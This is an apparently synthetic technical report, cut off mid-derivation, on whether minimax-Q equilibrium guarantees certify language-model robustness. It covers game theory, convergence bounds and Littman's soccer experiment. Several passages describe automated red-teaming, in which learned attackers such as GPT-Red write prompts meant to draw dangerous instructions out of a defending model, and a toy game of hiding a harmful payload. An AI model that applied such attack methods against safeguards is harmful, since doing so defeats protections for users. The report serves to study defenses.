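# Do minimax-Q equilibrium guarantees certify robustness against a learned attacker?

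## What are the game, the equilibrium and the certificate?

Minimax-Q is an algorithm for learning to play a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Littman introduced it in 1994 in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It extends Q-learning, a standard method in which a single program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. Minimax-Q looks for a way of playing that guarantees a minimum average score against any opponent.

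Developers of language models now train their systems in a related way. One model writes attacks, such as prompts meant to draw out dangerous instructions, another tries to withstand them, and both improve. Some researchers have argued that a defender at the equilibrium of this contest is safe against every possible input. In neural network verification, a robustness certificate is strictly defined as a proven claim about every input in some set.

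### The game and its equilibrium

A zero-sum stochastic game, which Littman and many computer scientists call a zero-sum Markov game, has two players and a set of states $S$. In each round the defender chooses an action from $A$ and the attacker chooses one from $O$, at the same time and without seeing each other's choice. The payoff function $R(s,a,o)$ gives the defender's score for the round, and the attacker's score is the negative of that. The transition function $T(s,a,o)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. A payoff $t$ rounds ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later payoffs count for less.

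Littman suggests reading the discount factor $\gamma$ as the chance that the game continues after the current move. Without discounting, some games have no optimal strategy, because a player can always do better by putting off a risky action a little longer.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let $\pi$ be the defender's policy and $\mu$ the attacker's. From a given starting state, the two together fix the defender's expected total payoff:

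$$V(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,o_t)\right).$$

How good is a policy $\pi$ on its own? There is no answer until someone names the opponent, since a policy that crushes one attacker may lose badly to another. Game theorists settle the matter by judging every policy against the opponent that makes it look worst. An attacker policy that holds $\pi$ to the lowest possible payoff is a best response to $\pi$, and the payoff that $\pi$ gets against it is the security level of $\pi$:

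$$\min_{\mu} V(\pi,\mu).$$

A cautious defender picks the policy with the highest security level. *Minmax and Maxmin*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, describes two agents who would want to play this way. One is a conservative player, and the other, who is mostly the kind found in computer security, is "a paranoid agent who believes everyone is out to get him".

The attacker can reason in the same manner from the other side and look for the policy that holds even the best defender down. In zero-sum games of the kind described here, if the sets of states and actions are finite, the two calculations meet at one number, the value of the game:

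$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}V(\pi,\mu)=\min_{\mu}\max_{\pi}V(\pi,\mu).$$

A pair of policies that reaches this number is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. In *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) the condition takes the form of a double inequality, for all $\pi$ and $\mu$:

$$V(\pi^*,\mu)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*,\mu^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi,\mu^*).$$

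The left half is the part that matters for safety, because it guarantees that a defender playing $\pi^*$ gets at least the value of the game, whatever policy $\mu$ the attacker switches to.

Such equilibria exist. Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953 and proved in the same paper that they have a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's rule depends on the current state and not on how much time has passed (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*). His model had finitely many states and actions. Play also had a non-zero chance of stopping at every step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*), which has the same effect as the discount factor.

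A zero-sum game has a unique value, but it can have more than one Nash equilibrium. This is often misstated. For example, Bowling and Veloso (2000) write in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that zero-sum games have a unique Nash equilibrium. If every payoff in a game is 0, every pair of policies is an equilibrium, so we can't infer anything about how a defender behaves from knowing that it is at equilibrium.

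The last term is exploitability, the distance between a policy's security level and the value of the game:

$$v^*-\min_{\mu}V(\pi,\mu).$$

Exploitability is zero for an optimal policy and positive for any other. Some papers add or average both players' shortfalls, but here only the defender's counts. It is a harsh measure. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares two chess programs, a strong one that loses to one very clever line of play and another that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because a worst-case opponent beats either of them every time.

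### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an attacker sends a message with text and an image, and hides a harmful payload in one of the two. The defender has time to inspect only one. The defender's payoff is 0 if it inspects the one with the payload and −1 otherwise. The game has one state and one round, so it fits in a table of the defender's payoffs.

| | Payload in text | Payload in image |
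|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects text | 0 | −1 |
| Defender inspects image | −1 | 0 |

The fixed choices "always text" and "always image" both have a security level of −1. If the defender always inspects text, for example, the attacker uses the image and wins every time.

Now let the defender inspect the text with probability $p$. Against a payload in the text it fails with probability $1-p$, for an expected payoff of $-(1-p)$. Against a payload in the image it fails with probability $p$, for an expected payoff of $-p$. The attacker will take whichever is worse for the defender, so the security level is

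$$\min\{-(1-p),\,-p\}=-\max\{p,\,1-p\}.$$

This is highest when $p$ and $1-p$ are equal, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which has a security level of −0.5.

If the attacker also tosses a fair coin, the defender finds the payload half the time wherever it looks, and so averages −0.5. Since the defender can guarantee itself −0.5 and the attacker can keep it from getting more, −0.5 is the value of the game and the pair of coin tosses is a Nash equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso use matching pennies, a game with the same structure, to illustrate that the best fixed choice depends on the opponent.

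A defender that has learned a slightly wrong policy might inspect the text 70% of the time, which gives it a security level of −0.7 and an exploitability of 0.2. Yet against an attacker who always uses the text, it scores −0.3, better than the optimal policy's −0.5. Testing the two defenders only on text attacks would therefore make the exploitable one look safer.

The optimal defender misses half of all payloads on average. An equilibrium policy guarantees the best average result a player can get in the worst case, but whether that is good enough depends on the value of the game. This game is hard for the defender, and its value of −0.5 would be disastrous in most security settings. The guarantee also holds only if the coin flip stays secret, because an attacker who could see where the defender was about to look would win every round.

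If the players repeat the same inspection forever with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$, the value satisfies $v=-0.5+0.9v$, so $v=-5$. With several states, each state has its own small table, whose entries combine the immediate payoff with the discounted value of what follows. Minimax-Q learning estimates these tables from experience and solves them as it learns.

### Adversarial training and the learned attacker

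Neural networks entered this picture through image recognition. A classifier that labels photographs correctly will often give a wrong label after changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is the practice of training a network on such altered inputs, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem:

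$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is an image drawn from the data $D$, and $y$ is its correct label. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make to the image, for instance all those that shift each pixel by no more than a small amount. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

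Loss is payoff with the sign flipped, so minimizing the worst-case loss is the same as finding the highest security level. The attacker moves second and knows the weights. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so it has no randomness to hide from the attacker.

Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for all changes in $\mathcal{S}$, then by definition no allowed attack fools the network. Checking this requires the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method starts at a random allowed change, repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves. For some images they restarted this search 100,000 times. The losses it reached clustered tightly, which is encouraging, but they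 acknowledge that the search could have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

That procedure is a hand-written search. A learned attacker is instead a model trained to make the defender fail, with a reward each time it succeeds.

The simplest alternative is a fixed attack set, a list of known attacks that developers train or test on. Such a list is easy to run and repeat, but it does not react to the defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at OpenAI and elsewhere, these datasets are usually limited in size, and models quickly overfit to their patterns while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The paper's learned attacker, also called GPT-Red, can send a draft attack to the defender, read the result, and revise the draft before submitting a final version.

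Exhaustive search, at the other extreme, would yield an exact best response and therefore the true security level, but it is hopeless for large games. Timbers and colleagues put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker at about $10^{160}$ decision points. The number of possible prompts to a language model is even larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are $10^{500}$ different prompts just 100 tokens long.

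A learned attacker covers some part of that space, and nobody knows in advance which part. One working attack proves that the defender's security level is no higher than the defender's payoff against that attack. But a long run of failed attacks shows only that this attacker did not find a working one with the training it had.

### The certificate

A robustness certificate closes that gap by proof. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), formally defines a certificate for image classifiers as a proof that a particular model, with particular weights, gives the correct label on every input in a particular set, typically all images within some distance $\epsilon$ of a given image. The certificate no longer applies if the model is retrained, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the set.

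A toy case shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing any. A classifier reads two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and answers "cat" whenever the score $2x_1-x_2$ is above zero. A cat image at $(0.6,\,0.3)$ scores 0.9. If an attacker may move each pixel by up to 0.1, the most damaging move is to lower the first pixel and raise the second, which reduces the score by $2\times0.1+0.1=0.3$ to 0.6. Every image within the attacker's reach is therefore still classified as "cat". If the attacker may move each pixel by up to 0.4, the lowest score is −0.3 and the certificate fails. In this case a real attack exists, at $(0.2,\,0.7)$.

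Li and colleagues set up the general case in the same way. They subtract a rival label's score from the correct label's score and find the smallest value of this margin over the input set. If that minimum is positive for every rival, the model is certified on that set. Computing the minimum exactly is NP-complete for deep networks, so the time required can grow very quickly with network size. Many methods compute a lower bound on the margin instead. A positive bound proves as much as a positive exact value, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the network may be robust and the bound merely loose. Other certificates are probabilistic, meaning the procedure may wrongly certify a vulnerable input with some small stated probability, such as 0.1%.

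The best attack found so far gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and the best proof gives a lower bound.

### Two kinds of guarantee

An equilibrium guarantee, like a certificate, is a floor, but it applies to $\pi^*$, an optimal policy in a specified game, rather than to the trained weights that a certificate must cover. Suppose a developer trains a network on the inspection game and it learns to inspect the text 70% of the time. The theorem about the fair coin still holds, but the network's security level is −0.7. Or suppose the network does learn the fair coin, and an attacker hides the payload in an audio file. The game's payoff table doesn't include that move, so the figure of −0.5 doesn't apply to it. The question is what else a developer would have to know about the network and the game before an equilibrium guarantee could serve as a certificate.

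*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) links equilibrium guarantees to robustness most directly, with a theorem that a defender at Nash equilibrium responds safely to any prompt. Its co-author Natasha Jaques has gone further in public. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), Jaques said the game was "pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model", and according to the abstract of Jaques's 2026 talk, *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, the procedure produces one. This matters in practice because more than a billion people use language models every week and commercial products are already trained against learned attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and used earlier versions of that attacker on each production model since GPT-5.2, but Wallace and colleagues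 still write that robustness "remains far from solved".

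## How does minimax-Q learning find an equilibrium, and when does it converge?

Shapley's proof that a stochastic game has a value also gives a way to compute it. The procedure starts with a guess of what each state is worth, uses these guesses to fill in a payoff table for each state, solves the tables, and repeats with the solutions as better guesses. Minimax-Q follows the same procedure but doesn't need the payoffs and transition probabilities to be known in advance.

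### Shapley's value iteration

Let $\operatorname{val}(M)$ be the value of a one-round game with payoff table $M$. For the inspection game it is −0.5. If $V_n(s)$ is the current guess for state $s$, the next guess is

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\operatorname{val}\left(R(s,\cdot,\cdot)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\cdot,\cdot,s')\,V_n(s')\right).$$

Here $T(s,a,o,s')$ is the probability that the game moves to state $s'$, and the dots stand for the actions that label the table's rows and columns. If every guess starts at 0, then $V_n$ is the value of a game that stops after $n$ rounds.

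*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) presents Shapley's original argument, which uses the chance of stopping instead of a discount factor. If play stops with probability at least $\sigma$ in every round and no payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the rounds after $t$ contribute at most $(1-\sigma)^tM/\sigma$. A game truncated after enough rounds is therefore nearly the same as the endless one.

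In the repeated inspection game there is only one state, so each step adds the same number, $0.9V_n$, to all four entries of the table. This shifts the value by that number and leaves the best policy alone:

$$V_{n+1}=-0.5+0.9\,V_n.$$

The guesses run 0, −0.5, −0.95, −1.355, −1.7195 and approach −5. The gap to −5 shrinks by a tenth each step, so after $n$ steps it is $5\times0.9^n$. Getting within 1% of −5 takes 44 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value would be −50 and the same relative accuracy would take 459 steps.

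The best policy in this game is a fair coin from the first step, but usually the best policy changes as the value is updated. In a worked example by Raghavan, the discount factor is 0.5 and the first payoff table has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If the players' choices match, the maximizing player collects the payoff and the game continues. Otherwise, all payoffs are zero from then on. The first table has the value 3/4, and the maximizing player picks the first row with probability 1/4. Once the table includes the value $v$ of continuing to play, the diagonal entries become $3+0.5v$ and $1+0.5v$, and the best mixture changes along with $v$. In the limit, the value is about 1.07 and the first row's probability is about 0.30.

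### Littman's update

Shapley's procedure needs the functions $R$ and $T$. Littman's 1994 algorithm does without them. The learner keeps a table $Q(s,a,o)$, which estimates the total payoff if the defender takes action $a$ and the attacker takes $o$ in state $s$, and both play optimally afterwards. After each round it observes the payoff $r$, the attacker's action $o$ and the next state $s'$, and it adjusts a single entry:

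$$Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma V(s')\right).$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new sample. The value of a state is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(s,\cdot)}\;\min_{o}\;\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a,o),$$

where the maximum runs over all ways of mixing the defender's actions. Ordinary Q-learning has $V(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$ in its place and keeps no record of what the opponent did. Littman called the extension "straightforward, though seemingly novel".

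The minimum runs over single attacker actions because mixing would not help the attacker here. Once the defender's mixture is fixed, an attacker who also mixes gets an average of the results of its single actions, and an average is never lower than the lowest of them. Thanks to this, finding $V(s)$ is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve exactly. Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game*, write it out:

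$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad&\zeta\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_a\rho(a)\,Q(s,a,o)\ge\zeta\quad\text{for every }o,\\ &\sum_a\rho(a)=1,\qquad\rho(a)\ge0\quad\text{for every }a.\end{aligned}$$

$\zeta$ is a lower bound on the defender's payoff, with one constraint for each attacker action. The largest possible $\zeta$ is $V(s)$, and the $\rho$ that achieves it is the defender's policy in that state. For one round of the inspection game, where $p$ is the probability of inspecting the text, the constraints are $-(1-p)\ge\zeta$ and $-p\ge\zeta$, and the solution is again $p=1/2$.

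Solving a linear program after every round takes a lot of computation, as Littman acknowledged. Games with alternating moves don't require this, because a player who can see the other's last move gains nothing by randomizing. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, prove that an equilibrium without randomness exists under mild conditions whenever only one player decides in each state, even if one player gets several moves in a row. An exchange in which an attacker writes a prompt and a defender reads it and replies has this form, as long as neither side hides anything.

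### Why the values settle down

Suppose for now that the learner could update every entry at once and average over all possible next states. One such sweep is an operator $H$ that turns a whole table into a new one:

$$(HQ)(s,a,o)=R(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,o,s')\,\operatorname{val}\left(Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\right).$$

To show that repeated sweeps converge, it is enough to show that $H$ brings any two tables closer together. This depends on a fact that Shreyas and Vijesh (2024), in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, state as a lemma:

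$$\left|\operatorname{val}(M)-\operatorname{val}(N)\right|\le\max_{a,o}\left|M(a,o)-N(a,o)\right|.$$

Changing each entry of a payoff table by at most $d$ changes the value of the game by at most $d$. If every entry of table $M$ is within $d$ of the matching entry of table $N$, then any mixture of actions earns at most $d$ more in $M$ than in $N$, whatever the attacker does. Its worst-case payoff is therefore at most $d$ higher in $M$, and so is the best worst-case payoff over all mixtures, which is the value of the game. Swapping $M$ and $N$ shows that the value of $N$ is also at most $d$ higher than that of $M$.

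Now take two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $\|Q_1-Q_2\|$ be the largest difference between matching entries. When we subtract $HQ_2$ from $HQ_1$ the payoffs $R$ cancel, which leaves

$$\begin{aligned}\left|(HQ_1-HQ_2)(s,a,o)\right|&\le\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,o,s')\left|\operatorname{val}(Q_1(s',\cdot,\cdot))-\operatorname{val}(Q_2(s',\cdot,\cdot))\right|\\&\le\gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|.\end{aligned}$$

The second step uses the lemma and the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. An operator with this property is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. It has exactly one fixed point, a table $Q^*$ with $HQ^*=Q^*$, because two fixed points at distance $d$ would satisfy $d\le\gamma d$, which is possible only if $d=0$. Each sweep multiplies the distance to $Q^*$ by at most $\gamma$, as in the inspection game.

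It remains to connect $Q^*$ with the security level. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of the table for state $s$ in $Q^*$, and let the defender always play the mixture that solves that table. By the constraints of the linear program, the payoff in the current round plus $\gamma$ times $V^*$ of the next state averages at least $V^*(s)$, whatever the attacker does. Chaining this over $t$ rounds gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i r_i\right)\ge V^*(s_0)-\gamma^t\max_s|V^*(s)|,$$

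and the last term vanishes as $t$ grows. The attacker in this argument may change tactics every round, remember the whole history, and know the defender's policy in full. The only thing it may not know is the outcome of the current coin toss. The same reasoning from the attacker's side shows that the defender cannot secure more than $V^*(s_0)$, so this is the value of the game.

### What the convergence theorem requires

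A real learner updates one entry at a time, from one random outcome. Littman had no proof in 1994 that this works, but Littman and Szepesvári (1996) supplied one in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*. Their theorem derives the convergence of an algorithm that updates entries one at a time from the convergence of a simpler one that updates them all together. The theorem later appeared in journal form in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999).

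The idea is easiest to see from the error in one entry. Let $D$ be the largest error anywhere in the table. After an update with step size $\alpha$,

$$|\text{new error}|\le(1-\alpha)\,|\text{old error}|+\alpha\gamma D+\text{noise}.$$

If the noise averages out, repeated updates reduce the entry's error to at most about $\gamma D$. Once this has happened to every entry, further updates reduce the largest error toward $\gamma^2D$, and so on. In Littman and Szepesvári's version, $G_t$ measures how much an entry's new value depends on its old value, and $F_t$ measures how much it depends on the rest of the table. The central condition is $F_t\le\gamma(1-G_t)$. Minimax-Q satisfies it with equality, since $G_t=1-\alpha$ and $F_t=\gamma\alpha$ for the entry it updates.

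The proof for minimax-Q assumes finitely many states and actions. The learner can then keep a separate entry for every combination of state and actions, and each linear program has finitely many constraints. The general theorem allows infinitely many states, but Littman and Szepesvári left its use for learning in such games to future work.

The learner must also update every combination of state, defender action and attacker action infinitely often. An entry's error shrinks only when the entry is updated, and the worst entry limits the accuracy of the whole table. The defender only partly controls whether this condition holds, because the attacker chooses its own action $o$.

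In the inspection game, minimax-Q can learn an exploitable policy if the attacker never tries one of its actions during training. Suppose that all entries start at 0 and that the attacker hides the payload in the text in every training round. The learner receives −1 for inspecting the image and 0 for inspecting the text. The two entries for a payload in the image stay at 0 because they are never updated. The linear program then returns the policy "always inspect the text" with a value of 0, and further training doesn't correct it. Against an attacker who switches to the image, that policy fails every round and scores $-1/(1-0.9)=-10$, while choosing by coin flip would guarantee an expected score of −5.

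Anderson and colleagues study this failure in games too large to explore fully, where the learner has to stop early. They show that the final policy may then do much worse than the learned values imply. They propose steering exploration with a given set of opponent policies, which can ensure that the learned security level holds against those opponents, but not necessarily against other attackers.

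The step sizes have to shrink, though not too fast. For each entry, the step sizes $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\ldots$ over its successive updates must satisfy

$$\sum_n\alpha_n=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_n\alpha_n^2<\infty.$$

The condition on the first sum ensures that the influence of the entry's starting value fades to zero. With $\alpha_n=1/n^2$ from the second update on, for example, half of the initial error remains permanently, because the starting value keeps a weight of $\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots=\tfrac12$. The condition on the second sum makes the noise die out. A constant step size of 0.1 violates this condition, and the entry keeps fluctuating because the latest random outcome always has a tenth of the weight. Setting $\alpha_n=1/n$, which gives a plain average of the samples, satisfies both conditions.

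If no payoff exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, no discounted total can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so the samples have finite variance and their average converges as the number of samples grows. Littman and Szepesvári require only finite variance, which is a slightly weaker condition than bounded payoffs.

The discount factor must also be below 1. According to Littman and Szepesvári, a learner that could update all entries at once would converge even without discounting, but one that updates them one by one mixes new and outdated estimates and might converge to the wrong values. Convergence depends on the operator used to compute each state's value as well. The lemma about $\operatorname{val}$ also holds for a maximum, a minimum, a median or a fixed weighted average, but not for the Boltzmann average, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its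 estimated value.

If all these conditions hold, the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1. The conditions don't require a skilled attacker. A purely random one is enough if it keeps trying every action, because the linear program computes the worst case over all attacker actions in the table rather than taking it from the training opponent's behavior. Co-training of language models differs greatly, because nobody can list the attacker's actions and the training opponent has to find the worst case itself.

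### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified soccer game between two players on a four-by-five grid. Each turn, both players choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the program carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and loses the ball if carrying it. Carrying the ball into the goal scores one point, then the board resets and either player may get the ball. The discount factor is 0.9. A defender who guesses right can block any predictable attack forever, so the player with the ball has to randomize to get past a good opponent.

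Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. For each algorithm, one policy trained against a player that moved at random and the other against another learner using the same algorithm. Littman then froze all four policies and played them against the random player and a hand-written player with simple rules for scoring and blocking.

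In the last and most telling test, Littman trained a separate challenger to beat each frozen policy. The challengers used ordinary Q-learning, which suits this task because a fixed opponent is just part of the environment. Each challenger was a learned attacker in this report's sense. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each frozen policy won.

| Policy | Against random player | Against hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
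|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and an optimal policy would win at least half of its completed games against any opponent. Neither minimax-Q policy did. The better one won 37.5% of about 4,400 games against its challenger. Littman described this policy as "beatable but only barely so", which seems generous. Each challenger also had limited training, so a stronger one might have done even better.

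The two Q-learning policies never scored against their challengers. Q-learning looks for a deterministic policy, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defense. Yet the policy trained by Q-learning against Q-learning had the best results of all four in the first two tests, including 76.3% against the hand-written player. Littman found that this policy had happened upon a perfect defense against that player. Testing only against the fixed opponents would have ranked one of the two most exploitable policies as the best.

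In theory, the choice of training opponent should not affect what minimax-Q eventually learns. It made a small difference in Littman's experiment, which suggested to him that the learning had not converged. This is plausible because the table is large. It has 19,000 entries, one for each of the 25 pairs of actions in each of the 760 arrangements of players and ball. A million steps average about 53 visits per entry, and the visits are far from evenly spread. Before convergence, a strong opponent helps because it steers play toward the positions that matter.

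The step sizes in this experiment don't satisfy the later theorem either, because their sum is finite. Littman multiplied $\alpha$ by 0.9999954 after every step, so it fell from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Even if the run had continued forever, the step sizes would have summed to only about 217,000 for the whole table, and convergence to the equilibrium would not have been guaranteed. That sum is still large enough for the starting values of frequently updated entries to stop mattering.

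### Littman's later view

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalled being unable to prove that minimax-Q converges, "although it sure seemed like it should". Littman had thought of Markov games as a generalization of the standard single-player model, but Shapley's proof for games (1953) came before that model (1957).

Littman concedes in the retrospective that the experiment's design was flawed. The training opponent influences which states the learner visits, and in a zero-sum game it has no reason to help. It could keep the learner in a small part of the game and then beat it badly in the rest. Littman thinks the R-max algorithm, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, handles this better. R-max builds an explicit model of the game and treats rarely visited states as if they gave the highest possible reward, which draws the learner toward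 them. It plays clearly worse than optimally on at most a polynomial number of steps.

Other critics had asked why the policy should be frozen at all, since a player that keeps learning can repair a weakness once someone starts to exploit it. Littman replies that it is reasonable to want a finished product that no longer learns, as in most of machine learning. He had also warned in the 1994 paper that an opponent can trick a player that never stops adapting by first teaching it a bad policy and then taking advantage of that policy.

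### How long does convergence take?

A theorem about infinitely many visits does not show a developer when to stop training. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, Bab and Brafman (2008) ran a large experimental comparison of algorithms, including minimax-Q and R-max, because they thought the convergence results gave no indication of how the algorithms would perform in practice.

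*Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) gave what seems to be the first bound on the error of minimax-Q after a finite number of samples. Lee models the error as a switching system, a control theory term for a system that switches between several linear rules. Here the rule changes whenever the best actions in the current table change. Lee then bounds the error between two simpler systems, one always above it and one always below, and shows that both shrink.

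Let $N$ be the number of entries in the table, and let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the probabilities of sampling the rarest and the commonest combination of state and actions. With a constant step size $\alpha$, the expected error after $k$ samples satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q_k-Q^*\|\le\frac{27\,d_{\max}N\sqrt{\alpha}}{d_{\min}^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}+\left(\text{terms that shrink at least as fast as }\rho^{k/2}\right),$$

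where $\rho=1-\alpha\,d_{\min}(1-\gamma)$. (Lee states the theorem for the Euclidean length of the error, but the results that it combines concern the largest error in any single entry, as here.) The first term never goes away, because a constant step size leaves some wobble. Reducing $\alpha$ lowers it, but also moves $\rho$ closer to 1 and slows everything down.

The assumptions are strong. Payoffs and starting values lie between −1 and 1, and every combination of state and actions has a positive probability. The samples are independent, with each state drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas in real play each state depends on the previous one. Lee expects the analysis to extend to that case with more work. During training, the adversary follows a fixed exploratory policy that the learner can observe, and it starts to oppose the learner only afterwards. Lee works with alternating moves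 and says simultaneous moves need only minor adjustments.

How many samples does the bound call for? If all combinations are equally likely, bringing the error down to $\epsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{N^4}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the size of the table takes sixteen times as many. For the repeated inspection game, with only four entries, getting each part of the bound down to 0.5 takes a step size of about $5\times10^{-11}$ and more than ten trillion samples.

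The actual game is much easier than the worst case the bound has to cover, which includes every game of a given size with any amount of noise. The two players' moves fully determine the payoffs, so a learner can safely use a step size of 1, and about 200 random samples are enough to bring every entry within 0.5 of its true value. Some looseness is expected for an easy game, but even for a table with four entries, this bound is far too loose to use for judging when a learned policy is close to equilibrium.

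There has been some progress since, though Gautam and colleagues still called the finite-time analysis of minimax-Q "largely underexplored" in November 2025. They describe work by Jeong and Lee that gives bounds for both the standard algorithm and a smoothed version, but only for learners that keep a separate entry for every combination of state and actions. Anderson and colleagues mention another algorithm that needs a nearly optimal number of samples in discounted games with alternating moves.

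Gautam and colleagues' own algorithm changes the target of the update from $r+\gamma V(s')$ to

$$w\left(r+\gamma V(s')\right)+(1-w)V(s),$$

with $w$ somewhat above 1. The extra push, known as successive over-relaxation, can make the contraction factor smaller and the learning faster. They prove that the number of samples grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, the same dependence on the error as in Lee's bound. The advance is that their proof allows the learner to replace the table with a weighted sum of features, so that it no longer needs an entry for every combination. In their experiments they used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

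## How much worst-case protection does a learned policy guarantee?

Under the convergence theorem, a learner's table reaches $Q^*$ only in the limit of infinitely many updates. A defender that plays from $Q^*$ has a very broad guarantee, which is weaker if the defender plays from an approximation instead. How much weaker depends on the largest error in the table and the length of the game.

### The guarantee at equilibrium

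The previous section's proof that $Q^*$ secures the value of the game rests on one set of inequalities, which the defender's equilibrium mixture satisfies in every state $s$:

$$\sum_a\pi^*(s,a)\,Q^*(s,a,o)\ge V^*(s)\qquad\text{for every attacker action }o.$$

However elaborate an attacker's plan, in any one round it comes down to picking one of these actions.

Littman's soccer game has 760 arrangements of players and ball and five moves for each player, which gives 3,800 inequalities. These cover all of the about $10^{531}$ opponents that assign one move to each arrangement, as well as opponents that randomize, remember earlier rounds or keep learning.

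The training opponent doesn't appear in the inequalities, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the defender has played against anything like its current attacker. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) defines the worst case just as broadly, over all opponent policies, including those that use the whole history of play. Testing against known attacks, however many, could not establish a guarantee this broad.

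The defender doesn't have to predict its attacker, a task that can be computationally intractable. Bai and colleagues prove that learning a best response to a fixed but unknown opponent is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, a learner sees strings of bits, each labeled by whether the bits at certain hidden positions add up to an odd number, and some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no fast algorithm solves it. The hardness result holds even in a game with two states and two actions per player, if the opponent's moves can depend on the past. Yet a learner can find an equilibrium of the same game in polynomial time.

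Every equilibrium policy also secures the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the defender learns. Together, these properties are the strongest argument for training toward an equilibrium.

### The cost of errors in Q

Suppose the defender has a table $\hat Q$ whose entries are all within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, and in each state $s$ it plays the mixture $\hat\pi$ that solves the matrix game $\hat Q(s,\cdot,\cdot)$. How far below the game's value can an attacker push the defender's expected return?

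Take a single round first. Moving from $\hat Q$ to $Q^*$ changes each entry by at most $\varepsilon$, so the worst-case payoff of $\hat\pi$ drops by at most $\varepsilon$. The value of the table also differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two, by the lemma about $\operatorname{val}$. Therefore

$$\min_o\sum_a\hat\pi(s,a)\,Q^*(s,a,o)\;\ge\;\operatorname{val}\left(\hat Q(s,\cdot,\cdot)\right)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V^*(s)-2\varepsilon.$$

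A defender that used $\hat\pi$ for one round and played optimally from then on would lose at most $2\varepsilon$. But it goes on using $\hat\pi$. Let $L$ be its largest shortfall from any starting state. The shortfall after the first round is at most $L$, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, so

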